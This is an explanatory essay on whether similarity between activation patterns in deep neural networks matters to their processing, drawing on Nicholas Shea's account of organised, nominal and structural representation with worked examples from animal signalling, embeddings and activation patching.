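# Organised representations in deep neural networks: when similarity between activation patterns matters to processing

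## Activation patterns as carriers of content

A deep neural network is a computer program, built from layers of simple units, that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer produces a pattern of activity. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy commonly treat these patterns as representations, meaning states that stand for something, such as an edge in an image or a day of the week. In *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) argues that the patterns in deep networks are typically "organised", meaning that similar patterns carry similar contents and that the network's processing relies on this. He takes the term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and finds the same idea in a remark about symbols in a review of deep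 learning by the computer scientists LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). The claim is hard to test because activation patterns are lists of numbers, and any two such lists resemble each other to some degree, even if the resemblance makes no difference to what the network does.

### From an input to an activation pattern

A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. When LeCun and colleagues wrote, the most popular such function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output over many examples and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training, rather than an engineer,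 determines what their units respond to.

A hidden layer of two units is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the input is the brightness of two pixels. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts the second brightness from the first. The second hidden unit has weights −1 and 2. Three images then give three results:

| Image | Brightnesses | First unit | Second unit | Activation pattern |
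|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 | −10 + 14 = 4 | (3, 4) |
| B | 11, 7 | 11 − 7 = 4 | −11 + 14 = 3 | (4, 3) |
| C | 2, 5 | 2 − 5 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0 | −2 + 10 = 8 | (0, 8) |

The last column gives the activation pattern for each input. An activation pattern is the list of activity values of all the units in the layer. When the weights are fixed, each input produces one pattern.

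A list of two numbers is also a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A layer's activation space contains all the patterns the layer could produce. For image networks, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, describe the layers up to a given point as a function *f* : *X* → *A*. This function maps an image in the input space *X* to a point in the activation space *A*, which has one dimension per unit. The geometry works as it does on the plane, although nobody can picture such a space for a network of realistic size.

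Three measures of similarity recur in the research on these spaces. Take the patterns for images A and B.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. For two activation patterns, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them at each unit. The distance between the patterns (3, 4) and (4, 3) is √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2, or about 1.41. A smaller distance means greater similarity.

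The dot product of two activation patterns is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. For the patterns (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Networks constantly compute dot products, because a unit's weighted sum is the dot product of the incoming pattern and the unit's weights.

The cosine of two patterns is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, where a pattern's length is its distance from zero. A and B both have length 5, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the patterns point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

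These measures can give different results. A and C lie 5 apart and have a cosine of 0.8, so A is more similar to B than to C by both distance and cosine. But the dot product of A and C is 32, higher than the 24 for A and B, because C is a longer vector. Whether two patterns count as similar therefore depends on the measure.

### Vehicle, content and downstream processing

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, and the content is what the vehicle represents. A vehicle can be correct or incorrect because it has content. In one of Shea's examples, a neuron fires faster the more objects there are in view, and its firing rate is the vehicle. If the rate represents that there are seven objects when there are only six, the neuron has misrepresented the scene, even though nothing is wrong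 with the firing rate as a physical state. In an artificial network, the vehicle is usually an activation pattern.

Downstream processing is everything the network computes from a given pattern onwards. For the patterns in the table, this would be whatever output units come next, while for a pattern early in a large network it includes dozens of further layers. The notion matters because a vehicle can have a property that makes no difference to later processing. In Shea's example, the spikes of two neurons may be closely synchronised, but that similarity has no causal relevance unless some later process detects and responds to synchrony.

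Researchers began calling hidden activation patterns representations in the 1980s, initially to make a point about what networks can compute. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observed that a network without hidden units maps similar input patterns to similar outputs, where similarity means how far the patterns overlap. Such a network depends on the coding of its inputs, so it cannot compute even exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) overlap least but require the same output. Adding a hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on solves the problem, because it sends the output unit a signal with weight −2, which cancels the effect of the two inputs. The output unit in effect receives (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 1), which changes how similar the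 pattern is to the others. Rumelhart and colleagues called this recoding an internal representation because the output depends on the recoded pattern rather than the original one. In the abstract of a companion paper, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), they made the stronger claim that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". The review by LeCun and colleagues describes image networks in the same terms: the first layer typically represents edges, the second arrangements of edges, and later layers parts of familiar objects.

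Engineers call any useful recoding a representation, whereas the philosophical use of the word requires contents that can be true or false of something. Shea notes that, according to many theories, content depends partly on how vehicles interact causally with one another and how they connect to the world at input and output. Hidden patterns have both sorts of connection, which is a reasonable but not conclusive ground for crediting them with content. A reader who doubts that a network represents anything can still ask whether its processing treats similar patterns alike, but not whether similar patterns have similar contents, and Shea's claim requires both.

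### Local and distributed coding

A network can assign items to units in two broad ways. In a local code, each item has its own unit, such as one for cat and another for dog. In a distributed code, each item corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. These definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in the founding volumes of connectionism, the movement to model thinking with networks of simple units.

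In a local code for three animals, cat is (1, 0, 0), dog is (0, 1, 0) and person is (0, 0, 1). Every pair lies √2 apart and has a dot product and a cosine of 0, so cat is no closer to dog than to person. The same point appears on a slide from a deep-learning tutorial at the machine-learning conference NIPS (2015): "Two symbols are equally far from each other". In a distributed code, if cat and dog share most of their active units and person shares few, the distances differ, and they can match how alike the three things are. This match isn't guaranteed, because distributed patterns could also be assigned at random, and their similarities would then mean nothing.

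In colour vision, for example, the eye has three types of receptor, each tuned to a different range of light. LibreTexts' *Categorization and Distributed Representations* explains that the eye encodes each visible frequency as a balance of activity across them. A yellow between red and green partly activates the red and green receptors, and a small shift in the balance corresponds to a small shift in hue, towards orange or chartreuse. Three types of detector can therefore cover a spectrum that would need a great many if each detected only one narrow band. Distributed codes save units in general, since ten on/off units can stand for only ten items in a local code but have 1,024 possible patterns in a distributed one.

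Hinton and colleagues qualified the contrast between local and distributed representations. They expected different modules for completely different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They also conceded that the two are hard to distinguish clearly, because if activity spreads from a local "chimpanzee" unit to its neighbours, many units are again active for one concept.

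Later work has mostly found distributed codes in trained networks, with exceptions. Researchers have reported a unit in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, that responds specifically to the actress Halle Berry. More often, a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues tested whether people find single units or distributed directions easier to understand in an image network. They took 80 units from ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and used the images that most excited each unit to derive a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the unit or the direction, then picked which of two further images belonged with them. Across 560 participants and 15,720 responses, people did significantly better with directions than with single units, and the gap was widest in the deepest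 layers. The network also relied more on the directions, since setting the activity along a direction to zero lowered its score for an image more than setting a single unit to zero did. The comparison may favour the directions slightly, because the experimenters chose, from ten candidates per unit, the one that was most often the most active. The results show which parts of a pattern people can interpret and the network relies on, but not whether the network treats patterns that lie close together alike.

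### Transformers and activation patching

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, nearly all of which are transformers, networks that process all the items of a sequence in parallel. In text, each item is a token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Every later module takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. Attention carries information between positions. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes the attention module at one position as taking a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on dot products. In a transformer, "the activation pattern" usually means the residual stream at one layer and one position, so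 a sentence of twelve tokens has twelve patterns per layer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an activation pattern by replacing it with another during a run and observing how the output changes. This method is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones, lets the run finish, and compares the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the scores move towards "Paris", that place carried information about the landmark. Repeating the swap at each place maps where the information is.

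The choice of sentence pair determines which content is isolated. Two sentences that differ only in the landmark isolate the landmark, and pairing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would isolate the language. Setting activations to zero would disturb everything they carry at once, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

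The result of a swap can also depend on its direction. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. If an output requires two components, for example, restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover the output, but corrupting either one in a normal run destroys it. Some models also contain backup components that partly take over when the usual ones fail, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

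*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that patching can only work if activations have a systematic structure; otherwise the foreign pattern would wreck the model's performance instead of changing its answer in the expected way. But Shea's claim requires more than systematic structure. A model could give every landmark an arbitrary code and look up the city for each code in a table. Patching the Louvre's code into the Colosseum sentence would still change "Rome" to "Paris", even though the distances between the codes played no part in the processing.

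Suppose the small network from the start of this section has one output unit with weights 4 and 3. Image A produces 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, image B produces 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25, and image C produces 4 × 0 + 3 × 8 = 24. The hidden pattern for A is close to that for B, at a Euclidean distance of 1.41, and far from that for C, at a distance of 5. Yet A and C produce the same output, while B produces a different one. Grouping the hidden patterns by distance would describe the layer accurately but would be a wrong guide to which images the network treats alike. For any trained network, the question is therefore whether its processing relies on the similarities between its hidden patterns or whether they are only something an observer can measure.

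## Nominal, organised and structural representation

The same question about similarity arises for signals that people and animals exchange, where it is easier to examine because the sender, the signal and the receiver's response can all be observed. Godfrey-Smith developed the idea of organisation for such signals, and Shea traces the term to Godfrey-Smith's 2017 paper *Senders, Receivers, and Symbolic Artifacts*. The background is a model of communication that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. In this model, a sender sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, while a receiver sees only the signs but can act. The sender follows a rule that maps states to signs, and the receiver follows one that maps signs to acts. Whether a feature of a sign matters depends on whether these rules are sensitive to it.

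### Lanterns, alarm calls and dancing bees

One of Lewis's examples was a lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to show one lantern if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, so that Paul Revere could prepare the right defence. The number of lanterns represents the route. In *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) points out that this code does not depend on two being more than one. A red lantern and a green one would have worked equally well, because Revere only had to tell the signals apart. Godfrey-Smith calls a system nominal when no natural relation between its signs plays a part in the communication.

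He then imagines that the sexton had a single lantern and made it brighter the larger the army he saw. This system is organised because the relation "brighter than" between signals corresponds to "larger than" between armies. The sexton could equally have dimmed the lantern for a larger army, provided that Revere read it that way. A single glow has no parts to rearrange, so organisation does not require anything like grammar. The relation between two glows carries no content, because Revere sees only one of them.

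Godfrey-Smith admits that the word "natural" is a stopgap. A relation is often defined formally as a set of ordered pairs, so any two signs stand in countless relations, most of them contrived. He means to exclude the contrived ones but has no exact test for them.

Nominal and organised systems both occur in nature. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, which direct hearers to look up, look down or climb, respectively. Each type of call represents a type of predator. The system is nominal because similarities between the calls give the monkeys no information about the predators. This would be true even if the eagle call sounded more like the snake call than like the leopard call.

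A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance for the other workers. The number of waggles varies with the distance to the nectar, and the angle of the dance with its direction. In Shea's example, a dance of four waggles represents nectar 400 metres away. The dance is organised because similar numbers of waggles represent similar distances and a single mechanism in the watching bees responds to all the dances.

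### One rule for the whole family

Shea defines organisation for families of representations. A family consists of alternatives that exclude one another: a lantern has one brightness at a time, and a dance has three waggles or four but not both. The family is organised if and only if a systematic function, "at the level of the whole family", fixes its contents and has the effect that similar vehicles represent similar contents. For the honeybee, Shea's figures suggest the function

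distance to nectar = 100 metres × number of waggles.

Three waggles represent 300 metres and four represent 400. The distances are close because the numbers of waggles are close and the same rule converts both into distances.

Similar vehicles can also have similar contents by coincidence. In her review *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, the philosopher Camp (2021) remarks that the vervet system could just as well have one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism. Shea uses a case with thirteen mechanisms to show what his definition excludes. Suppose bees had a separate mechanism for each number of waggles from one to thirteen, and the seventh happened to send them 700 metres, the eighth 800 metres, and so on. An observer who recorded every dance and the resulting flight would get the same list as for real bees. But a mutation could make the seventh mechanism send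 bees 200 metres without affecting the other twelve. With a single mechanism, a mutation that raised the conversion to 120 metres per waggle would lengthen all thirteen flights and keep them in order.

Philosophers describe this as the difference between a function in extension, the list of pairs, and a function in intension, the rule that produces the list. The two kinds of bee share the list but not the rule, and Shea's definition concerns the rule. The mantis shrimp may be a real example close to the imagined case. Shea cites evidence that it has a separate detector for each of a dozen colours and no common scale of similarity between them.

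Shea suggests that the content should come from the rule, even if the list alone would predict every flight, because the mechanism in the bees responds to the number of waggles as a variable. A theory that ties content to causes and effects will therefore assign contents to the whole range of the variable at once. Shea calls this plausible and leaves the full argument to theories of content. If he is right, a table of signals and meanings is not enough to establish organisation, because the same table is compatible with either one mechanism or thirteen.

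Organisation can also come from shared parts. "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps" are similar because they share a name, and their contents are similar because both are about Layla. Shea therefore reserves the term "mere organisation" for organised families whose individual members have no parts that carry content. His example is a bath thermometer that is bluer in cold water and redder in hot water. The coloured patch has left and right halves, but this division has nothing to do with the temperature the patch represents.

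### Maps and place cells

On a map, each dot represents a town, and the gap between two dots represents the distance between the towns. The gap has its own content, which can be wrong even if both dots are labelled correctly. Shea calls this a structural representation, a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent.

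His example from the brain is a group of neurons in the rat's hippocampus known as place cells. While the rat moves about, the activity of these cells correlates with its location. When the rat is not travelling, the same cells also fire in chains that correspond to possible routes, and picking the shortest chain between two cells is a way of picking the shortest route between two places. The chains differ in which cells fire and in what order. Each cell represents a location, and when one cell activates another during such a calculation, the activation represents that the second location is near the first. The cells need not be arranged in the brain as the places are arranged in the world, and according to Camp they are not.

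Shea denies that the honeybee dance is a structural representation, although it can look map-like because an ordered set of dances corresponds to an ordered set of distances. No bee compares one dance with another. Each watching bee reacts to the number of waggles in a single dance, so the relation between dances makes no difference to where any bee flies. That relation also holds between separate representations, unlike the gap between two dots on a single map.

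A single dance has two significant features, the waggles and the angle, which might seem to be parts in a relation. Camp reports that Shea, in his 2018 book, answers that one function takes the duration of the waggling to distance and another takes orientation to direction, and that the two features occur in the same dance only for convenience. Godfrey-Smith is less sure that they are separate. He can make sense of a dance with a definite duration but no direction, but he doubts that a bee could dance in a definite direction for no definite duration. If the two features cannot be separated, he thinks, they are more like the words of a sentence than two independent signals. The dance would then no longer be a clear case of mere organisation. It would still not be a map, since no relation between the angle and the waggles represents a relation between the direction and the distance.

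The philosopher Ruth Millikan sees more structure than this in the dance. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, she argued that the time and place of a signal are part of its meaningful structure. An alarm call means roughly that there is danger here and now, so a call an hour later has a different content. The time and place of a dance would likewise be among its parts. Shea replies, without arguing the point at length, that time and place are not aspects of the vehicle that can vary to give different contents, as the subject and predicate of a sentence can. He adds that the bees are not sensitive to the interval between dances, so it cannot be a relation that carries content.

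Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, give a fuller answer for alarm calls. They accept that the time of a call contributes to its content, but point out that the hearer doesn't have to interpret it. A monkey that treats a call as a sign of danger will take cover at once, without having to work out which time the call refers to. If the call meant danger at this time next week, the hearer would need a rule for getting from the time of the call to the time of the danger. We can therefore test a feature by asking whether the receiver needs a rule to interpret it, and by that test time and place add little to either calls or dances.

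### Two further requirements

Shea notes, but does not adopt, two requirements that Planer and Godfrey-Smith add for signalling between senders and receivers. The main conditions in their account appear in their example of an alarm call that is louder when the threat is closer. A relation between signs, "louder than", must correspond to a relation between states of the world, "closer than", and receivers must use that relation. If callers are louder when more agitated, but hearers notice only whether there is a call, the loudness is an unused by-product and the system is nominal.

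Shea drops the condition on receivers, but he also classes a system as nominal if similarities between its vehicles play no role in how processing unfolds, which would cover loudness that no hearer responds to. The accounts differ more in how precise the correspondence has to be. For Planer and Godfrey-Smith, a system is organised if the correspondence is rough and "encoded" if it follows a definite rule. In their example of such a rule, the call for a threat *N* metres away has a loudness of 110 − *N* decibels, so it would be 80 decibels for a leopard at 30 metres and 70 for one at 40. Shea's "systematic function" resembles their encoding more than their organisation, and a loose tendency without any rule might not satisfy his definition.

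Planer and Godfrey-Smith combine this scale with another that concerns parts. Signs are atomic if they share no parts with other signs in the system. They are composite if they share parts whose order is irrelevant, and combinatorial if the order matters. The result is a table of nine cells, some of which have only hypothetical examples:

| | Nominal | Organised | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic** | Many animal alarm calls | Calls whose loudness roughly tracks a predator's distance | Calls whose loudness precisely tracks the distance |
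| **Composite** | Bird song in which hearers notice only whether certain syllables occur | Early stages of the honeybee dance | The honeybee dance today |
| **Combinatorial** | A few gesture sequences of great apes | Words, which share more parts with words of the same class | Sentences |

In their view, syntax belongs in the bottom right cell, where signs have ordered parts and a rule gives that order a meaning. In binary, for example, 110 stands for six, and the same digits in reverse, 011, stand for three. Reassigning the numerals to numbers at random would keep their ordered parts but remove their syntax.

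The table lists the honeybee dance among composite and encoded signs, whereas Shea treats it as merely organised. The table also has no separate category for structural representation. The distinction between an organised family and a map is therefore Shea's addition, and other philosophers have questioned it.

### Analogue representation and Ramsey's categories

Other writers use the term "analogue" for much of what Shea calls "organised". Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* gives the example of a liquid thermometer, in which the liquid rises with the temperature. A column of 74 centimetres is taller than one of 73, whereas "74" on a digital thermometer is only a different string of digits from "73".

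*Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) rejects the long-standing view that analogue representation must be continuous, like the liquid in the thermometer. Its evidence is historical analogue computers that worked in discrete steps. Shea likewise holds that an organised family of representations need not be continuous, nor "dense" in the sense that a third representation always lies between any two. A bee's waggles, for example, come in whole numbers, so there is no dance between one with three waggles and one with four.

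Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, define analogue systems as those that use interpretive rules to map structural features of the vehicles onto structural features of the contents. They measure how analogue a system is in three independent ways, so a system can be partly analogue and partly symbolic. Shea identifies organisation with what they call analogue mirroring, which is central to their account. He himself claims only that organisation is one of several features that theorists have associated with analogue representation, and he does not try to settle which of them defines it.

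In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey divides representations differently. He distinguishes structural representations from input–output representations, which are the states that a computational process takes in and gives out, and from receptors, which are states that are supposed to represent something because it reliably causes them. Shea places organised representations closest to the input–output kind. He says that receptors can be nominal or organised, and that most of the standard examples are organised. A neuron whose firing rate represents the number of objects in view is an organised receptor. Shea objects that Ramsey's notion of structure conflates a content-carrying relation within one representation with a series of processing steps that corresponds to a series of contents.

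### The disputed line between organisation and structure

Camp accepts the distinction in principle but doubts that the rat's hippocampus illustrates it yet. She describes three ways a brain could use the same set of place cells to find routes.

In the first system, the brain keeps a list of pairs of cells between which the rat has moved. To plan a route, it searches the list for pairs that can be joined end to end, labels each route with its number of pairs, and selects the route with the lowest number. The second system replays the firing sequences of earlier journeys, joins them where they share a cell, tracks the length of each route by its duration, and selects the shortest. In the third, activity spreads from the cell for the starting point to every cell that has fired with it, then to the neighbours of those cells, until it reaches the cell for the goal. Cells with fewer than two active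 neighbours then switch off, and the rat heads for the adjacent place whose cell is still active.

All three would get the rat to its food, but they would fail in different ways. The list and the replay can both miss a route or introduce a copying error, while the spreading activity cannot, because it covers the whole array at once. But the list and the replay keep a stable record of each route, which the rat might use for something else. Camp concludes that the case for structural representation is not yet conclusive, and so neither is the contrast between organised and structural systems.

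In his reply to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea agrees that whether something is a structural representation depends on the details of the mechanism. He compares each entry in the list to a little sentence and denies that the list is a structural representation. He counts the replay as one because the brain uses the firing of one cell after another, and the time this takes, to track how close the places are. He reserves the term "map" for the spreading activity, because it represents the spatial relations across much of the rat's surroundings together. Shea grants that much of the data he had cited would also fit the list. Replying to another reviewer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer, he concedes that the evidence that such offline firing guides navigation is not conclusive either. These concessions don't undermine the distinction, but its best example from the brain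 remains provisional.

Comparison raises a further difficulty. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine an animal that hides food and stores the age of each hiding place as the strength of a connection between two neurons, with stronger connections for more recent items. To find out which of two items it hid later, the animal compares the two strengths. They present this as an organised system. But both vehicles are present together and the outcome depends on which is stronger, so "stronger than" seems to represent "hidden more recently than", as in a structural representation. Shea could reply that the mechanism takes in two separate values and that the relation between them is not a further cause, as he says of a neuron that adds up the firing rates of two others. That reply is less convincing for a comparison, because the relation is what the animal needs to find out.

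Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, would drop the distinction, arguing that structural representations are just analogue ones. A thermometer typically represents along one dimension, and the same analysis extends to photographs, maps and three-dimensional models, which represent along several. This explains well why a map and a thermometer seem alike, but it leaves Shea's distinction in place, because that depends on whether anything uses the relations. A traveller who measures the gap between two dots on a map uses a relation within it. The honeybee dance also varies in two dimensions, but no bee uses a relation between two dances. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, applies the same test to large language models, whose activation patterns count as structural representations only if some computation acts directly on the relations between them, however many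 dimensions they vary along.

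## Variation that processing uses and variation that it ignores

The names "Pam" and "Sam" differ by one letter, and neither looks much like "Zadie", but this doesn't affect anyone's reasoning about three people with these names. If Pam is taller than Sam and Sam is taller than Zadie, then Pam is taller than Zadie, and the inference would work equally well if Sam's name were Bartholomew. Shea illustrates this with the list "Pam, Sam, Zadie, Zadie", where all that matters is that the last two entries are the same name and the others are different names.

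Activation patterns vary along as many dimensions as the layer has units, and they vary in practically any network, including one that has learned nothing. Shea means more than this when he calls them organised.

### Symbols in the narrow sense

Shea takes his account of what names lack from LeCun and colleagues. In the "logic-inspired" approach to cognition, as they describe it, the only property of a symbol instance is that it is "either identical or non-identical to other symbol instances", and any internal structure it has is irrelevant to its use. To reason with such symbols, a system must bind them to the variables in rules of inference, as when Pam, Sam and Zadie replace *x*, *y* and *z* in a rule about who is taller than whom. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the same three researchers again contrast symbols, whose meaning lies in their relationships to other symbols, with the vectors inside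 a network, which have "a rich similarity structure" of their own.

The definition fits nominal systems such as Revere's lanterns, and it leads Shea to qualify his own statement that similarity is irrelevant in them. Two vehicles must still be similar in the minimal sense of being the same type, and recognising that they are can require processing. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) gives the example of an English speaker who hears "salad salad" and has to recognise one word twice, despite small differences in pronunciation. A symbol in the narrow sense can therefore have a vehicle that varies by degrees, as long as the variation stops mattering once the system has identified the symbol.

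Shea distinguishes three other meanings of "symbolic". It can mean that a representation has parts that combine, as words do in a sentence. It can mean that operations on the representation follow rules rather than associations. Or it can mean that a system is model-based, meaning it represents how things in the world are related, for instance causally or spatially. These properties can occur without one another. A vervet's alarm call is a symbol in the narrow sense but has no parts that combine. A map represents spatial relations but is not a symbol in the narrow sense, because graded differences in the distances between its dots matter.

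Arguments about whether networks "use symbols" often concern one of these other meanings. *Whither Symbols* (2025) illustrates three properties that researchers have traditionally taken as evidence that people process symbols, and finds all three in modern networks. One is productivity, the ability to produce new items, as when a language model that has seen "Brazil" generates "Brazilianisms". A network could produce new words using vectors whose similarities matter a great deal, so this result doesn't settle whether the model's internal vectors are symbols in the narrow sense.

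### Three conditions

Shea's claim about networks combines three conditions:

1. The vehicles differ from one another by degrees.
2. Downstream processing treats similar vehicles similarly, and does so because they are similar.
3. One rule for the whole family maps similar vehicles to similar contents.

The claim that patterns vary along dimensions amounts to the first condition alone.

Letters and words easily meet the first condition. A handwritten "a" can lean a little or a lot, and "Pam" is closer in spelling to "Sam" than to "Zadie". Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, gives the font of a printed sentence as a property with no bearing on its content, whereas word order determines whether a dog bites or is bitten. The resemblance between names affects only which name a reader takes in, since a hurried reader is more likely to mistake "Pam" for "Sam" than for "Zadie". Once she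 has read "Sam", she thinks about Sam just as she would if the print had been perfect.

Looking at the vehicles alone is not enough to check the second condition, as the example of synchronised spikes shows. Suppose two neurons each fire ten times a second, and their spikes arrive anywhere from 1 to 40 milliseconds apart. If the next neuron responds only to the number of spikes, it receives twenty a second in every case and their timing has no effect. If it responds more strongly the closer together the spikes arrive, the timing meets the second condition. Shea thinks some processes in the brain may well respond to synchrony.

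Processing can also use a dimension on one occasion and ignore it on the next. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea describes a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which macaques judged either the colour or the motion of an array of moving dots. Activity in the prefrontal cortex varied along one dimension with the colour and along another with the motion, and the task determined which dimension guided the monkey's answer. On a motion trial, the colour dimension made no difference to the judgement, yet Shea still treats it as having content. The second condition must therefore concern what the processing would do across a range of tasks, which agrees with his definition of a processing structure as a set of dispositions. So variation that makes no difference to a network's processing on one kind of prompt may still make a difference on another.

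### Token numbers and embeddings

Language models ignore how close token numbers are to each other. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokeniser gives each token a whole number. Suppose "river" is 501, "invoice" is 502 and "stream" is 9,000. The number for "river" is much closer to the number for "invoice" than to the number for "stream". *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains that the number serves only to distinguish a token from the others in the vocabulary.

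The model uses the number to find a row in a table. *Compressing Large Language Models with PCA Without Performance Loss* (2025) states the step formally. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens and embeddings of length *D*, the table *E* has *V* rows and *D* columns, and

embed(*t*) = *E*[*t*],

where *t* is the token's number and *E*[*t*] is the row with that number. If an engineer exchanged the numbers of "invoice" and "stream" and moved the matching rows of the model's tables, every output would stay the same. Token numbers therefore meet the first condition and fail the second.

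In word embeddings, similarity between vectors matters to processing. LeCun and colleagues report that a network trained to predict the next word in news stories learned very similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and for Sweden and Norway. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) attributes the closeness of synonyms to the training text, where they appear with the same or similar neighbouring words. This establishes only that the vectors resemble one another in an interesting way. *Deep Learning for AI* adds the second condition, that if the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they will have very similar causal effects on other vectors.

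At the model's output, this follows from the arithmetic. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, analyses the usual method, in which the model condenses the context *X* into a vector Θ(*X*) and gives each candidate token *v*, with embedding *E*<sub>*v*</sub>, a probability proportional to

exp(*E*<sub>*v*</sub> · Θ(*X*)).

If the embeddings of "river" and "stream" differ by a small vector *d*, their dot products with the context vector Θ(*X*) differ by *d* · Θ(*X*). This difference is also small unless Θ(*X*) is very long, so the model gives the two words similar probabilities wherever they might occur. The calculation covers only the network's last step. A small difference between embeddings earlier in the network passes through many layers before the output, and these layers can enlarge or remove it.

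Wang also shows why training should arrange the embeddings in this way. He compares the contexts of two tokens on a scale from 0, when they occur in the same contexts equally often, to 1, when they share none. Under regularity assumptions, accurate prediction forces the distances between embeddings to match these differences within a margin of √(ε/*p*), where ε is the model's prediction error and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token. With an error of one in a million, the margin is 0.1 if the rarer token accounts for one in 10,000 tokens of text. If it accounts for one in a million, the margin is 1, which is the whole scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In a simulation, a model had to discover 16 groups of tokens from next-token prediction alone, and the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

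The theorem concerns similarity of context, which differs slightly from similarity of meaning. For example, "hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same sentences, and their embeddings could be close because both words describe temperature, even though they are opposites. Applying the third condition therefore requires some care in specifying which contents the close vectors share.

Small models trained on arithmetic illustrate this, because numbers have an obvious order that the embeddings need not follow. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a model that places the numbers from 0 to 10 on a plane. The even numbers are spaced out at the top and the odd ones are bunched in the centre, so 3 sits among the other odd numbers rather than between 2 and 4. In *Context Staircase* (2026), a model that learned addition also separated odd numbers from even ones. Another model learned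 modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, and arranged its numbers in a ring on which 20 follows 1 and 39 follows 20. In all three models, close vectors seem to represent numbers that play similar parts in the task rather than numbers that are close in value.

### The same codes with two readers

A small example shows how the three conditions differ. A sensor in a bakery counts the loaves in an oven and sends a code of two numbers to a timer. The first number is the count, and the second is ten minus the count. The baking time should be 10 minutes plus 2 minutes per loaf. The timer could compute this as a weighted sum, with weights of 3 on the first number and 1 on the second, or it could use a look-up table with a separate entry for each code.

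| Loaves | Code | Weighted sum | Entry in the look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 7) | 9 + 7 = 16 | 16 |
| 4 | (4, 6) | 12 + 6 = 18 | 18 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 15 + 5 = 20 | 20 |
| 9 | (9, 1) | 27 + 1 = 28 | 28 |

Both columns have the same codes and the same baking times, and similar codes lead to similar times in each. The difference appears when someone rewires the sensor so that four loaves produce (9, 1) and nine loaves produce (4, 6). The baker can adapt the look-up table by swapping two entries, and the timer then works as well as before. No change of weights can make the weighted sum give the right times for all the loaves. The codes for three and five loaves already fix the weights at 3 and 1, because only these values give 16 and 20 minutes. With those weights, the timer bakes four loaves for 28 minutes instead of 18.

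The two timers also differ on codes that are not in the list. Six loaves produce the code (6, 4), for which the weighted sum gives the correct 22 minutes, while the look-up table has no entry. As with the two kinds of bee, the timers also differ in how far a change to the mechanism spreads. Changing a weight alters every baking time in a regular way, while changing a table entry alters only one.

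With the original sensor, only the first timer has organised codes. The look-up table fails the second condition because the similar times it produces for (3, 7) and (4, 6) don't depend on the similarity between those codes. The weighted sum with the rewired sensor fails the third condition. The timer still gives (4, 6) and (5, 5) similar times, but these codes now stand for nine loaves and five loaves, so the bread burns or comes out raw.

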